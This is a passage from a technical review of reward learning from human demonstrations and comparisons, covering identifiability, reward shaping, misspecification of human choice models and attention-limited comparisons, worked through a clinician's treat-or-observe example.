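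Li and colleagues argue for the joint objective by comparing the methods on a single decision among a few options. Suppose there are two treatments, A and B. The records contain 1,000 decisions, 600 of them for A, while only one of ten comparisons favours A. The sequential method multiplies the odds from the two sources, 600 to 400 and 1 to 9, and so chooses A only about 14 per cent of the time, even though there are 100 times as many decisions as comparisons. AIHF pools the counts if w₁ equals the ratio of records to comparisons, which gives 601 out of 1,010, or about 60 per cent. Multiplying the odds also overshoots when the sources agree. If both favour A by 60 to 40, the sequential method chooses A 69 per cent of the time.

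Pooling is sensible if both sources reflect the same preferences with similar reliability, because the larger source then gives the better estimate. It works poorly if the 600 decisions for A were made because the pharmacy often ran out of the alternative. In that case, the ten comparisons might be the only direct evidence of what the clinician thinks, and AIHF would nearly ignore them. Developers can lower w₁, but they would need to know that something was wrong with the records.

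### Comparisons to define values, decisions to weigh them

Feedback and demonstrations can be used to learn different things. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to learn what a value such as efficiency or sustainability means in a particular setting. It then uses IRL on demonstrations to learn how much each person cares about that value.

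They used comparisons in the first task because decisions alone may not show how all the options rank. If someone always chooses a over b and c, her decisions show that a is best but not how b ranks against c. A definition of a value has to rank all the options, including those that nobody chooses. It also has to specify how far apart they are, because the second task trades one value against another. In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient. If the sustainability scores were half as large, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and she would take the city route with the same weights.

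Plain answers of "better" or "worse" may not determine how far apart the trajectories' scores are. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask experts to rate, from 0 to 1, how much more one trajectory promotes a value than another. They fit a separate reward network for each value, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the rating in place of a yes-or-no label. If the fit is exact and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, their learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect a person's preferences among them.

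The second task is maximum-entropy IRL with the learned values as features. It may involve fitting only two or three weights, so it is a much smaller problem than learning a whole reward function from behaviour.

The method could suit a hospital where clinicians agree on what "burden" means but differ on how much it matters. It assumes that they do agree on the meaning, that each of them combines values by a weighted sum with no negative weights, and that experts can grade comparisons precisely. Where experts can't, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings on a fixed scale and converting them into grades. But if the experts rate survival from 1 to 10 and burden from 1 to 5, the learned scores for survival will be spread more widely, and the weights inferred from a clinician's decisions will shrink or grow to compensate. The weights would still predict her choices, but they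 wouldn't reliably show what she cares about most.

### When the two sources disagree

Demonstrations and stated judgements can conflict for good reasons. Bıyık and colleagues cite 2017 research by Basu and others suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A clinician's prescriptions may likewise reflect what patients will accept or what the pharmacy stocks, while her answers to hypothetical questions leave out these constraints.

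Suppose the clinician chose C from the three treatments in ten recorded cases, but said A was better than C in ten comparisons. With β at 5 for both sources, the Bayesian calculation gives w = 0.5 a probability of 0.88. At that value, she would be expected to choose C only 30 per cent of the time and prefer A to C only half the time, yet she did each ten times out of ten. The calculation favours a compromise that fits neither her actions nor her answers because it uses a single reward function to explain both.

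Giving each source its own rationality coefficient, as DemPref and LEOPARD allow, changes the result completely.

| β for records | β for comparisons | Probability of w = 0.3 | Probability of w = 0.5 | Probability of w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 5 | less than 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | less than 0.01 |

The data are the same in every row. The developers conclude that the clinician puts survival first if they treat the records as noisy, and that she cares most about avoiding burden if they treat the comparisons as noisy. These seemingly technical coefficients therefore determine whether the inferred values follow her past behaviour or her present opinion.

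They matter even when the sources agree. In the earlier example, the choice of B and the preference for A over C gave w = 0.7 a probability of 0.47. If the clinician answers comparisons less reliably than the developers assumed, with a β of 1 instead of 5, the probability should be 0.34, barely above the one third they started with. Overstating a source's reliability makes the system too sure of what it has learned. A low β is also a poor remedy for bias, because it allows for random mistakes, and a driver who is always bolder than she would like her car to be is making a systematic one. Lowering the coefficient for her driving reduces its influence without correcting for the boldness.

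In the video-game procedure, the balance between demonstrations and comparisons depends on settings unrelated to how reliable each source is. The imitation penalty has a fixed weight and margin, while comparisons alone leave the scale of the reward arbitrary. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial. A larger scale would make the margin matter less and let the policy depart further from the expert. T-REX avoids the conflict by using demonstrations only as the material to be ranked and learning the reward from the ranking. The value-system method uses the two sources to estimate different quantities, so they cannot contradict each other directly, but a mistake in the definition of a value passes into the weights.

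Developers can detect a conflict between sources by fitting the reward to each one separately before combining them. In the example, with β = 5, fitting to the ten records alone gives w = 0.3 a probability of 0.99, while fitting to the ten comparisons alone gives w = 0.7 the same probability.

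## Theory: what the data can and cannot determine

Even if the hospital had unlimited records and unlimited answers, and the clinician chose exactly as the softmax assumes, the developers might still be unable to work out her reward function, because different reward functions can produce the same data. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. The results below assume that the developers know the choice model, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If they also had to infer what mistakes she tends to make, they could not distinguish those mistakes from her values using her behaviour alone.

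### Reward shaping

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode. Shaping changes a reward function r into

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where the expectation runs over the states s′ that may follow action a. The change works like an advance payment. The clinician receives γΦ(s′) for the state she is moving to and pays Φ(s′) back at the next step, when discounting has made the two amounts equal. Over a long course everything cancels except the Φ of the starting state, which she cannot influence. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

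It doesn't change a softmax policy either. Kang gives a short proof, shown here with β = 1. As before, the future value of a state is V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

1. Guess that shaping turns Q(s, a) into Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).
2. Then V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), because subtracting the same number from every Q in a state lowers the logarithm of the sum by that number.
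3. Check the guess: r′(s, a) + γ E[V′(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γ E[V(s′)] − γ E[Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation for Q′ has only one solution, so the guess is right.
4. Every action in a state loses the same Φ(s), so the factor exp(−Φ(s)) cancels from the top and bottom of the softmax, and the choice probabilities stay the same.

Shaping is also the only ambiguity of this kind. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the entropy-regularised version. Rearranging the softmax gives

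r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The developers can observe π but not V. Cao and colleagues show that V can be any function, and that each V gives exactly one reward function that explains π. If two reward functions explain π with values V₁ and V₂, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the reward functions differ by shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same result. With 100 patient states and four treatments, there are 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy gives only 300 independent numbers. One number per state is missing, and more records from the same environment will not determine it.

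### Treat or observe

Suppose that each month a clinician either treats an unwell patient or observes. Treating gives a reward of −2.5 and a 0.8 chance of recovery, while observing gives a reward of −2 and a 0.5 chance. Recovery ends the episode with a value of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always treating is worth −2.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = −3.05, and always observing is worth −2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = −3.64. Treating is better despite its lower monthly reward because it tends to end the illness sooner.

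Shaping the reward with Φ(unwell) = −10 changes the reward for a month of treatment to −2.5 − 1.8 + 10 = 5.7 and the reward for a month of observation to −2 − 4.5 + 10 = 3.5. Both policies gain 10 in value, so treating is still best, and a softmax clinician with β = 1 would treat 53 per cent of the time under either reward function. But the two functions imply opposite immediate priorities, since a month of treatment is worse than a month of observation by 0.5 under the true one and better by 2.2 under the shaped one.

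The difference affects the advice once the drug becomes less effective. Suppose resistance cuts the recovery chance under treatment to 0.5. Treatment then offers no better chance of recovery than observation and has a lower reward, so the true reward function favours observing. A planner that still uses 5.7 and 3.5 will recommend treating, because the 5.7 includes credit for future recovery based on the old recovery chance. With the new chance it would be 3.0, and the planner would recommend observing, but the developers can't correct the figure because they don't know Φ.

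They could instead let the reward depend on the outcome as well as the action. The shaped reward for treating would then be 7.5 if the patient recovers and −1.5 if not. These figures average 5.7 before resistance and 3.0 after it, so the advice would change correctly. But this form of reward is ambiguous in another way, because a softmax policy depends only on the average reward over outcomes. The true −2.5 for treating could come from 0 for recovery and −12.5 for continued illness, or from −5 for recovery and 7.5 for continued illness. Under resistance the first pair averages −6.25 and the second 1.25, so the recommendations are opposite.

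Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result. If rewards can depend on outcomes, a reward function that fits the data perfectly can assign any average reward to each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. This holds for any data that can be computed from Q, including the records of both softmax and perfect decision-makers. With such data, success in a new environment depends on further assumptions, stated or not.

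### What remains open with each kind of data

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined. They assume β is known wherever choices are noisy. All the kinds of data below also leave the rewards for impossible events undetermined.

| Unlimited data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by someone who never errs | Any reward function with the same best actions | Yes |
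| Softmax decisions | Shaping, and the split of a reward between outcomes | Yes |
| Softmax comparisons of complete courses | Shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ | Yes |
| Softmax comparisons of pieces of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons | Scale, and sometimes more | Not always |
| Error-free choices between gambles on complete courses | Scale, and shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ | Yes |

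Perfect decisions give the least information about the reward. A reward of 1 for treating and −1,000 for observing fits them as well as the true rewards do. In states that a perfect decision-maker never enters, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it gives her no reason to enter them.

Under the softmax, the frequency of someone's mistakes shows how large the difference in reward is between her options. If she never errs, her choices reveal only the order in which she ranks them. Suppose she ranks full recovery above partial recovery and partial recovery above death. This ranking doesn't determine whether an operation that leads either to full recovery or to death is better for her than a drug that reliably brings partial recovery, because that depends on how far apart she places the three outcomes. Asking her to choose between gambles, such as the drug and the operation at various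 odds, would reveal those distances. The information in mistakes, by contrast, depends on the exact form of the softmax, and Skalse and colleagues note that it would be lost under many other kinds of noise.

The entry "nothing" in the table applies only if a clinician compares pieces of different lengths, including a single step against no step at all. She would find such questions strange. Without them, the data cannot determine a constant added to the reward, because it cancels from every difference in reward.

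### When the ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the developers' question. If the hospital wants the best policy for the patients and drugs in its records, shaping doesn't matter, even if the planning algorithm falls short of the optimum, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and preserves their order. The ambiguity that remains after observing perfect decisions can do harm, because it preserves the best policy but not the ranking of the others, and Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often produce one of the others.

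Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when a language model answers a single question, since every candidate answer gains equally, but it can be dangerous when a course of events may end early. Suppose the developers have compared treated and observed patients only over equal periods of illness, and their reward estimates are 5 too high. Treating then gets 2.5 and observing gets 3. Always treating is worth 3.05 and always observing 5.45, so the planner chooses to observe, because every further month of illness now earns a reward. The developers cannot detect the error from these comparisons, but they can detect it from the clinician's records, because she treats more often than this reward function predicts.

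Shaping does matter if the hospital expects new drugs or different patients, as in the case of resistance. It also matters if someone wants to infer the clinician's priorities from the fitted numbers. Two reward functions can fit her records equally well even though only one of them implies that she thinks a month of treatment is worse than a month of observation.

### Narrowing the possibilities

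Each remedy below adds an assumption or a new kind of data. The table shows what some of them imply about the clinician, who treats 53 per cent of the time before resistance. All four reward functions predict that figure exactly.

| Assumption | Reward for treating | Reward for observing | Predicted share treated under resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing is worth −2, which is true | −2.5 | −2 | 38% |
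| Observing is worth 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 62% |
| Both actions have the same reward | −0.98 | −0.98 | 50% |
| Φ(unwell) = −10 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 90% |

**A reference action.** Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance it was replacing the engine. If the action is a₀, the softmax gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s),

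in which only V is unknown. There is one equation per state, so the developers can solve for V and then calculate the other rewards. If they know that observing is worth −2, they get V = −2 + 0.45 V + 0.75, since the clinician observes 47 per cent of the time and −log 0.47 is about 0.75. This gives V = −2.27 and a reward of −2.5 for treating, which is correct.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is right for the original environment, but a value chosen for convenience can produce wrong predictions in other environments. If the developers set the reward for observing to zero, they will expect the clinician to treat 62 per cent of the time under resistance, when she would treat 38 per cent of the time. A month of untreated illness is rarely worth zero, even though "doing nothing" is a tempting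 reference action in medicine.

The adversarial method that taught the disabled robot to crawl relies on restricting rewards to depend only on the state. Kang shows that the method's guarantee also requires that outcomes are not random, that transitions link the states closely enough, and that training reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. Cao and colleagues extend the basic result to random outcomes, provided there are enough actions with sufficiently different effects. In the clinician example, the restriction means attributing all her treatment to a dislike of illness and none of her restraint to the burden of the drug. The restriction would be reasonable only if the state recorded side effects and costs.

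Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the decision-maker has the same reward function in both. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or in how heavily the person discounts the future. Resistance, for example, changes the transition probabilities. After this change, the clinician's use of treatment falls from 53 to 38 per cent under the true reward, but would rise to 90 per cent under the shaped reward. Records from before and after resistance would therefore rule out the shaped reward.

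The change between the two environments must affect some actions more than others, and the clinician must know about it. If she has not noticed the resistance, she will keep treating 53 per cent of the time. Developers who assume she has noticed will infer rewards of −0.64 for treating and −0.75 for observing, and conclude that she prefers a month of treatment for its own sake.

**A known end date.** Kim and colleagues (2021) found that a single environment can be enough if decisions stop at a fixed time and the reward stays the same until then. Cao and colleagues explain that this result assumed no randomness in outcomes and no reward at the end, but that it extends to random outcomes and any known final reward. The approaching end provides the variation that a second environment would otherwise supply. If nothing after the last month mattered to the clinician in the example, she would treat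 38 per cent of the time in that month, 48 per cent one month earlier and 51 per cent two months earlier. Her choice in the last month depends only on immediate reward, and the earlier months show how much weight she gives to the future. The result requires that patients can reach every state and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different mixtures of states. Few clinical decisions have an end date after which nothing matters.

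If the reward may differ from month to month, a fixed end date no longer helps, because each month has its own unknown values. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) propose two ways to choose among the possibilities. One is to prefer the explanation in which the reward changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period until no single reward function can explain it, and then starts another. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. The method would suit a clinician whose aims changed once, when a new guideline appeared, better than one whose aims drifted. Several reward functions may still fit the same period, and the algorithm then picks one.

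The other proposal is to assume that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few underlying features. For example, a clinician might always care about symptoms and side effects but weigh them differently as an illness progresses. The developers don't have to name the features in advance. Finding the smallest number of features is a hard problem, so the method solves an easier approximation. Under both proposals, the developers choose the simplest explanation, but the records cannot confirm that it is true.

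The developers can add comparisons in which the clinician sees two patients who were unwell at the start of a month and are still unwell at the end, one of whom had the treatment. The patients now have the same prospects, so they differ only in what happened during the month. With β = 1, she prefers the treated course with probability 0.38 under the true reward and 0.90 under the shaped one. These probabilities match the shares treated under resistance, because resistance also makes the two actions differ only in immediate reward.

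The clinician's answers to this question show that treating is worth 0.5 less than observing, but not what either is worth. Both values can be calculated by adding the records. The log of her odds of treating is 0.11, which must equal −0.5 − 0.27 V, so V is −2.27 and the two rewards are −2.5 and −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, two sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone if each rules out something the other allows. The calculation requires the right β for her answers. If they were twice as reliable as assumed, the developers would infer a difference of 1 instead of 0.5.

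The matched comparison works here because the reward depends only on the state and action. If it also depended on the outcome, the shaped rewards for two patients who stay unwell would be −1.5 and −1. These differ by the same amount as the true rewards, so her answer would not distinguish the shaped rewards from the true ones. But shaping of that form does no harm under resistance, and comparisons between patients with different outcomes would show how the reward is split.

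When people agree about some items more than others, comparisons determine less about the rewards. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each answer from a language model has an average reward and a spread, and the probability of a preference depends on the difference in averages divided by the combined spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scale of the rewards or the constant that can be added to every average. To fix both, they also ask whether each item meets two fixed standards. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward of at least 0 and "good" means at least 1. If 84 per cent of judgements call a treatment acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, the average is 1 and the spread is 1. If the figures are 69 and 50 per cent, the average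 is still 1 but the spread is 2. This method assumes that judgements follow a normal distribution and that everyone means the same thing by the two standards.

Rewards with several objectives introduce a further ambiguity. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people say that two options are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. Their model predicts answers from the sum of the differences on each objective and from how unequal those differences are. Swapping the objectives changes neither quantity, so one could not tell from the answers which of two learned scores stands for speed and which for safety.

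### How much data it takes

A reward function can be identifiable in theory but impossible to estimate from the data a hospital has. Cao and colleagues warn that the two-environment method depends on its equations being well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the inputs change the solution only slightly. Suppose resistance reduces the recovery chance only from 0.8 to 0.78. The theorem still applies, but the clinician's use of treatment falls by less than one percentage point, from 52.8 to 52.0 per cent. With 2,500 decisions from the later period, the typical sampling error is one percentage point. If the measured share were one point too high, the developers would conclude that treating is worth 0.25 more than observing, when it is worth 0.5 less. If resistance instead reduced the recovery chance to 0.5, the same error would move the estimate only from −0.5 to −0.46.

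Most of Skalse and colleagues' results assume unlimited data, so they don't show which source gives a good estimate with the least data. In their theory, if people's choices follow a softmax model, comparisons of complete trajectories leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward function than demonstrations in the same environment. Someone with unlimited comparisons would therefore learn nothing more from demonstrations. The reasons to combine the two sources are that comparisons are costly and the choice model may be wrong.

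Well-chosen comparisons can still settle some questions with few answers. Ten answers about matched pairs would usually be enough to tell a preference rate of 38 per cent from one of 90 per cent, and so to reject the shaped reward in the example. It is harder to show that the clinician considers a month of treatment any worse than a month of observation, because 38 per cent is much closer to 50 per cent than to 90. That difference would reach two standard errors after about 65 answers.

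## Theory: when the assumed model of the human is wrong

The identifiability results assume that the choice model, the discount factor and the transition probabilities are known, but developers will rarely know any of them exactly. A mismatch between the assumed choice model and how people actually choose is called misspecification. If small mismatches caused only small errors in the inferred reward, then improving the model of human choice would steadily improve the estimates. But if small mismatches can cause large errors, a model that predicts a doctor's prescriptions almost perfectly could still be badly wrong about what she values.

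### Which errors IRL tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which differences between a person's behaviour and the assumed model leave the inferred reward correct. They assume unlimited records of that behaviour and define "correct" in two ways. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

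| Assumed model | What it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | What it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Softmax, with perfect choices assumed from the next step on | Any behaviour in which she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong β |

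The softmax does well on the weaker standard because the fitted Q is highest for the action she takes most often. If that action is the best, the exact pattern of her mistakes doesn't matter. The maximum-entropy version, which the treat-or-observe examples use, is less robust. It accounts for her later mistakes, so the action she takes most often need not be the best.

A wrong β only rescales the reward, which is harmless when the records are the only source of data and nothing else fixes the scale. The error can matter once developers add comparisons, as it did for the clinician whose records and answers conflicted.

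None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be at least that far from the true one. A nearly correct discount factor therefore does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022.

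In the treat-or-observe example, a wrong model of the clinician can cause either a mild error or a serious one. The clinician treats 53 per cent of the time, her discount factor is 0.9, and a month of observation is worth −2. Developers who know the −2 but assume a discount factor of 0.8 infer that treating is worth −2.39 instead of −2.5, which is a small error given that their discount factor is fairly far off.

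Suppose a month of observation is worth −100 and a month of treatment −148.6. She still treats 53 per cent of the time, because the burden of treatment almost exactly offsets the benefit of ending the illness sooner. Developers who assume a discount factor of 0.91 instead of the correct 0.9 will infer −149.6 for treatment. With the correct discount factor, always treating is slightly better than always observing (−181.2 against −181.8). Under the inferred reward, always treating appears to be worth −182.4, so a planner would recommend observing.

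Following that advice leaves the patient only 0.6 worse off. But 0.6 is the gap between the best policy and the worst, and Skalse and Abate's distance is scaled to that gap, so the error counts as the largest possible. Their theorem is a reason for caution in finely balanced decisions with large amounts at stake on both sides, as in many treatment decisions for serious illness.

A second result concerns small errors from any source, including sampling error. For any choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two reward functions with nearly opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour. In a single decision with β at 1, a clinician who gains 0.02 from treating will treat 50.5 per cent of the time, and one who loses 0.02 will treat 49.5 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point in the treatment rate therefore reverses the inferred preference.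 This matters little if β is right, but it may matter a great deal if the clinician's choices are nearly even because she is hurried.

### A milder bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a similar negative result in a different way, and then a positive one. They measure error in the choice model as the KL divergence between the assumed and true choice probabilities, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

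The negative result applies to continuous actions, such as doses. For any set of records, there is a possible clinician whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, and for whom the recorded doses were the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half the largest possible squared distance. In the proof, her probabilities differ from the model only at the exact doses in the records. Such a clinician might be likely to prescribe 12.5 mg but very unlikely to prescribe 12.4 or 12.6. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, and they are surely right about doses.

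Their positive result excludes these spikes by assuming that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. In other words, its graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence in the states she visits),

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector and θ* the true one. As the choice model improves, the guarantee improves with it.

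The bound is tighter when c is larger. For a single decision between two treatments, with the difference in their rewards as the only parameter, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first treatment. The constant c is the smallest value of this curvature over the range of differences the developers consider possible. If the difference lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the error to about 0.44. If it lies between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.7. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the error limit requires a quarter of the divergence.

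Concavity can fail in ordinary problems too. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this is false. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the condition largely unexamined and assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. They also object to the squared distance, because doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any ranking, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank everything in opposite orders.

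The two papers are therefore compatible. A clinician who gains 0.02 from treating is almost the same as one who loses 0.02 by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the two are opposites by Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues' measure is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know how strongly to recommend a treatment, as long as β is known. If β is unknown, the size of the inferred difference means little, and the hospital can rely only on its sign.

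### Separating values from biases

An obvious remedy is to learn the choice model from the data along with the reward, but different choice models can fit the same records and lead to different recommendations. Suppose the clinician treats in only 30 per cent of months and that, as before, observing is worth −2. Two accounts of her choices predict exactly this rate. If she gives the future its proper weight, with a discount factor of 0.9, the records imply that a month of treatment is worth −3.65. Always observing is then the better policy, and the system should support her restraint. If she considers only the current month, the records imply that a month of treatment is worth −2.85. Always treating is then better, at −3.47 against −3.64 for always observing, and the system should recommend treatment more often than she uses it.

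Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that preferring the simpler explanation won't settle such cases. Call the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour her planner. Three absurd explanations always fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
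- She has no goals, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- Her planner picks the worst action instead of the best, and her reward function is the negative of the one she seems to have.

These explanations are short, even if they seem contrived. Any pair of planner and reward function that explains her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so the simplest pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The first two explanations add only a few fixed instructions to that description, so they are within a constant of the length of the simplest explanation. A true account of her psychology would also specify how she would act if she had other values, so it is probably longer, and a preference for simplicity would count against it.

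The argument shows that developers must assume something about how a person's values and behaviour are related, and that neither more records of behaviour nor a general preference for simplicity can replace that assumption. It doesn't show that learning a person's values is impossible. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For example, few would believe that a clinician who treats pain is trying to cause it.

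In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases from her behaviour across many similar tasks. Adding tasks is not enough, because a planner that always picks the worst action, combined with reversed rewards, fits her behaviour in a hundred tasks as well as in one. A task with a known goal rules out that planner. For example, the hospital could give the clinician an exercise in which treating deducts 2.5 points, observing deducts 2, and the other conditions match the original example. She would treat 53 per cent of the time if she weighs the future properly and 38 per cent if she is short-sighted. About 45 decisions would put these predictions two standard errors apart. The developers could then use the planner they had learned to interpret her records.

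That inference depends on her bias being the same in the exercise and in the clinic. She may plan carefully in an exercise but think only of today's complaint in a ten-minute appointment. The developers would then conclude that she is far-sighted, attribute her restraint in the clinic to her values, and become more confident in the wrong answer. The inference also requires her to adopt the points as her goal, which she may not do if she thinks the scoring is medically foolish.

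The alternative is to assume that she is roughly rational and look for departures. This rules out the reversed planner but does not distinguish short-sightedness from a dislike of treatment, since both are modest departures from how some sensible clinician would act. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues themselves concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

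Knowing the type of bias is valuable. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming that a person's choices follow a softmax harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for her to consider. An observer who assumes softmax choice infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

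### Comparisons under limited attention

Comparisons avoid some of these difficulties, because the person doesn't have to plan, but she still has to notice what distinguishes the options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a comparison as

log-odds = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward she would see after full consideration. The default η covers whatever favours an option regardless of merit, such as its position on the page. The attention β is a rationality coefficient that may differ from one comparison to the next. The form comes from an economic theory in which people pay a cost for each unit of information they process, and β is one divided by that cost. Xing treats the formula as a motivated assumption, since the theory yields it exactly only under special conditions.

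Under this model, an even split of answers can mean either that the options are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it can only mean the first.

If attention is the same everywhere, it only rescales the rewards. If it varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when most answers to every question are right. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The table uses his figures with their free scale set to 0.4.

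| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

This could happen if the summaries of treatments B and C share a layout, so that their differences stand out, while the summary of A is organised differently.

A Bradley-Terry reward function needs the log-odds to add up. If A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2.0, then A should beat C by 2.4, but the observed figure is 0.4. No set of rewards fits all three, so the fit has to compromise. For small log-odds it is approximately a least-squares fit. With C fixed at zero and each pair compared equally often, it chooses rewards x for A and y for B to minimise

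(x − y − 0.4)² + (x − 0.4)² + (y − 2.0)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 0.8 and 2y − x = 1.6, so x is 1.07 and y is 1.33. Solving the exact likelihood equations gives x = 0.98 and y = 1.11. Both solutions rank B above A, and more answers of the same kind will only make this result more precise.

Counting majorities would have given the right order here, but only because the example has no defaults. Xing shows that when the defaults are unknown, any set of rewards can explain the answers. With no defaults, we can tell from the answers which option in each pair is better but not by how much, because a small difference that she sees clearly can produce the same log-odds as a large one that she barely notices.

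Low attention also makes each answer less informative. To decide which of two options is better when the difference is either δ or −δ, with a chance of error of at most α, one needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

answers, even if β is known. For an error rate of 5 per cent and a difference of 1, this gives a minimum of 4 answers when attention is 1 and 324 when it is 0.1. A tenth of the attention requires a hundred times the answers, so a hospital may do better to pay for ten careful comparisons than for several hundred quick ones.

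Xing looked for signs of varying attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. He split the observed log-odds into a part that some set of scores could produce and a cyclic remainder, like the mismatch in the three-item example. The remainder made up 4.2 per cent of the total weighted sum of squares. In data simulated from the best Bradley-Terry fit, chance alone produced a remainder of 2.5 per cent on average, and of more than 3.5 per cent one time in twenty. The result weakened to p = 0.06 when he counted ties as half a win for each side.

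The votes therefore give fairly good evidence that no single set of scores explains them, but the misfit is small compared with the three-item example, where the corresponding share is about 31 per cent. A reversal in the Arena is therefore plausible mainly between models that already score almost the same. Xing points out that pooling different voters and prompts can also produce cycles, so attention may not be the cause. The test also cannot detect when voters consistently favour a familiar format, because that default itself behaves like a score and adds up around every loop, and so becomes part of the fitted reward.

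Other measurements could help distinguish a close comparison from a difficult one. In a visual task with known answers, Xing found that response times carried information about how large the difference was, while the choices carried almost none.

### A teacher who is still learning

IRL usually treats the person's policy as fixed. A clinician prescribing a new drug, however, is still learning how well it works, so her early prescriptions reflect what she believed then. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices when the person sees the reward after each choice but the observer does not.

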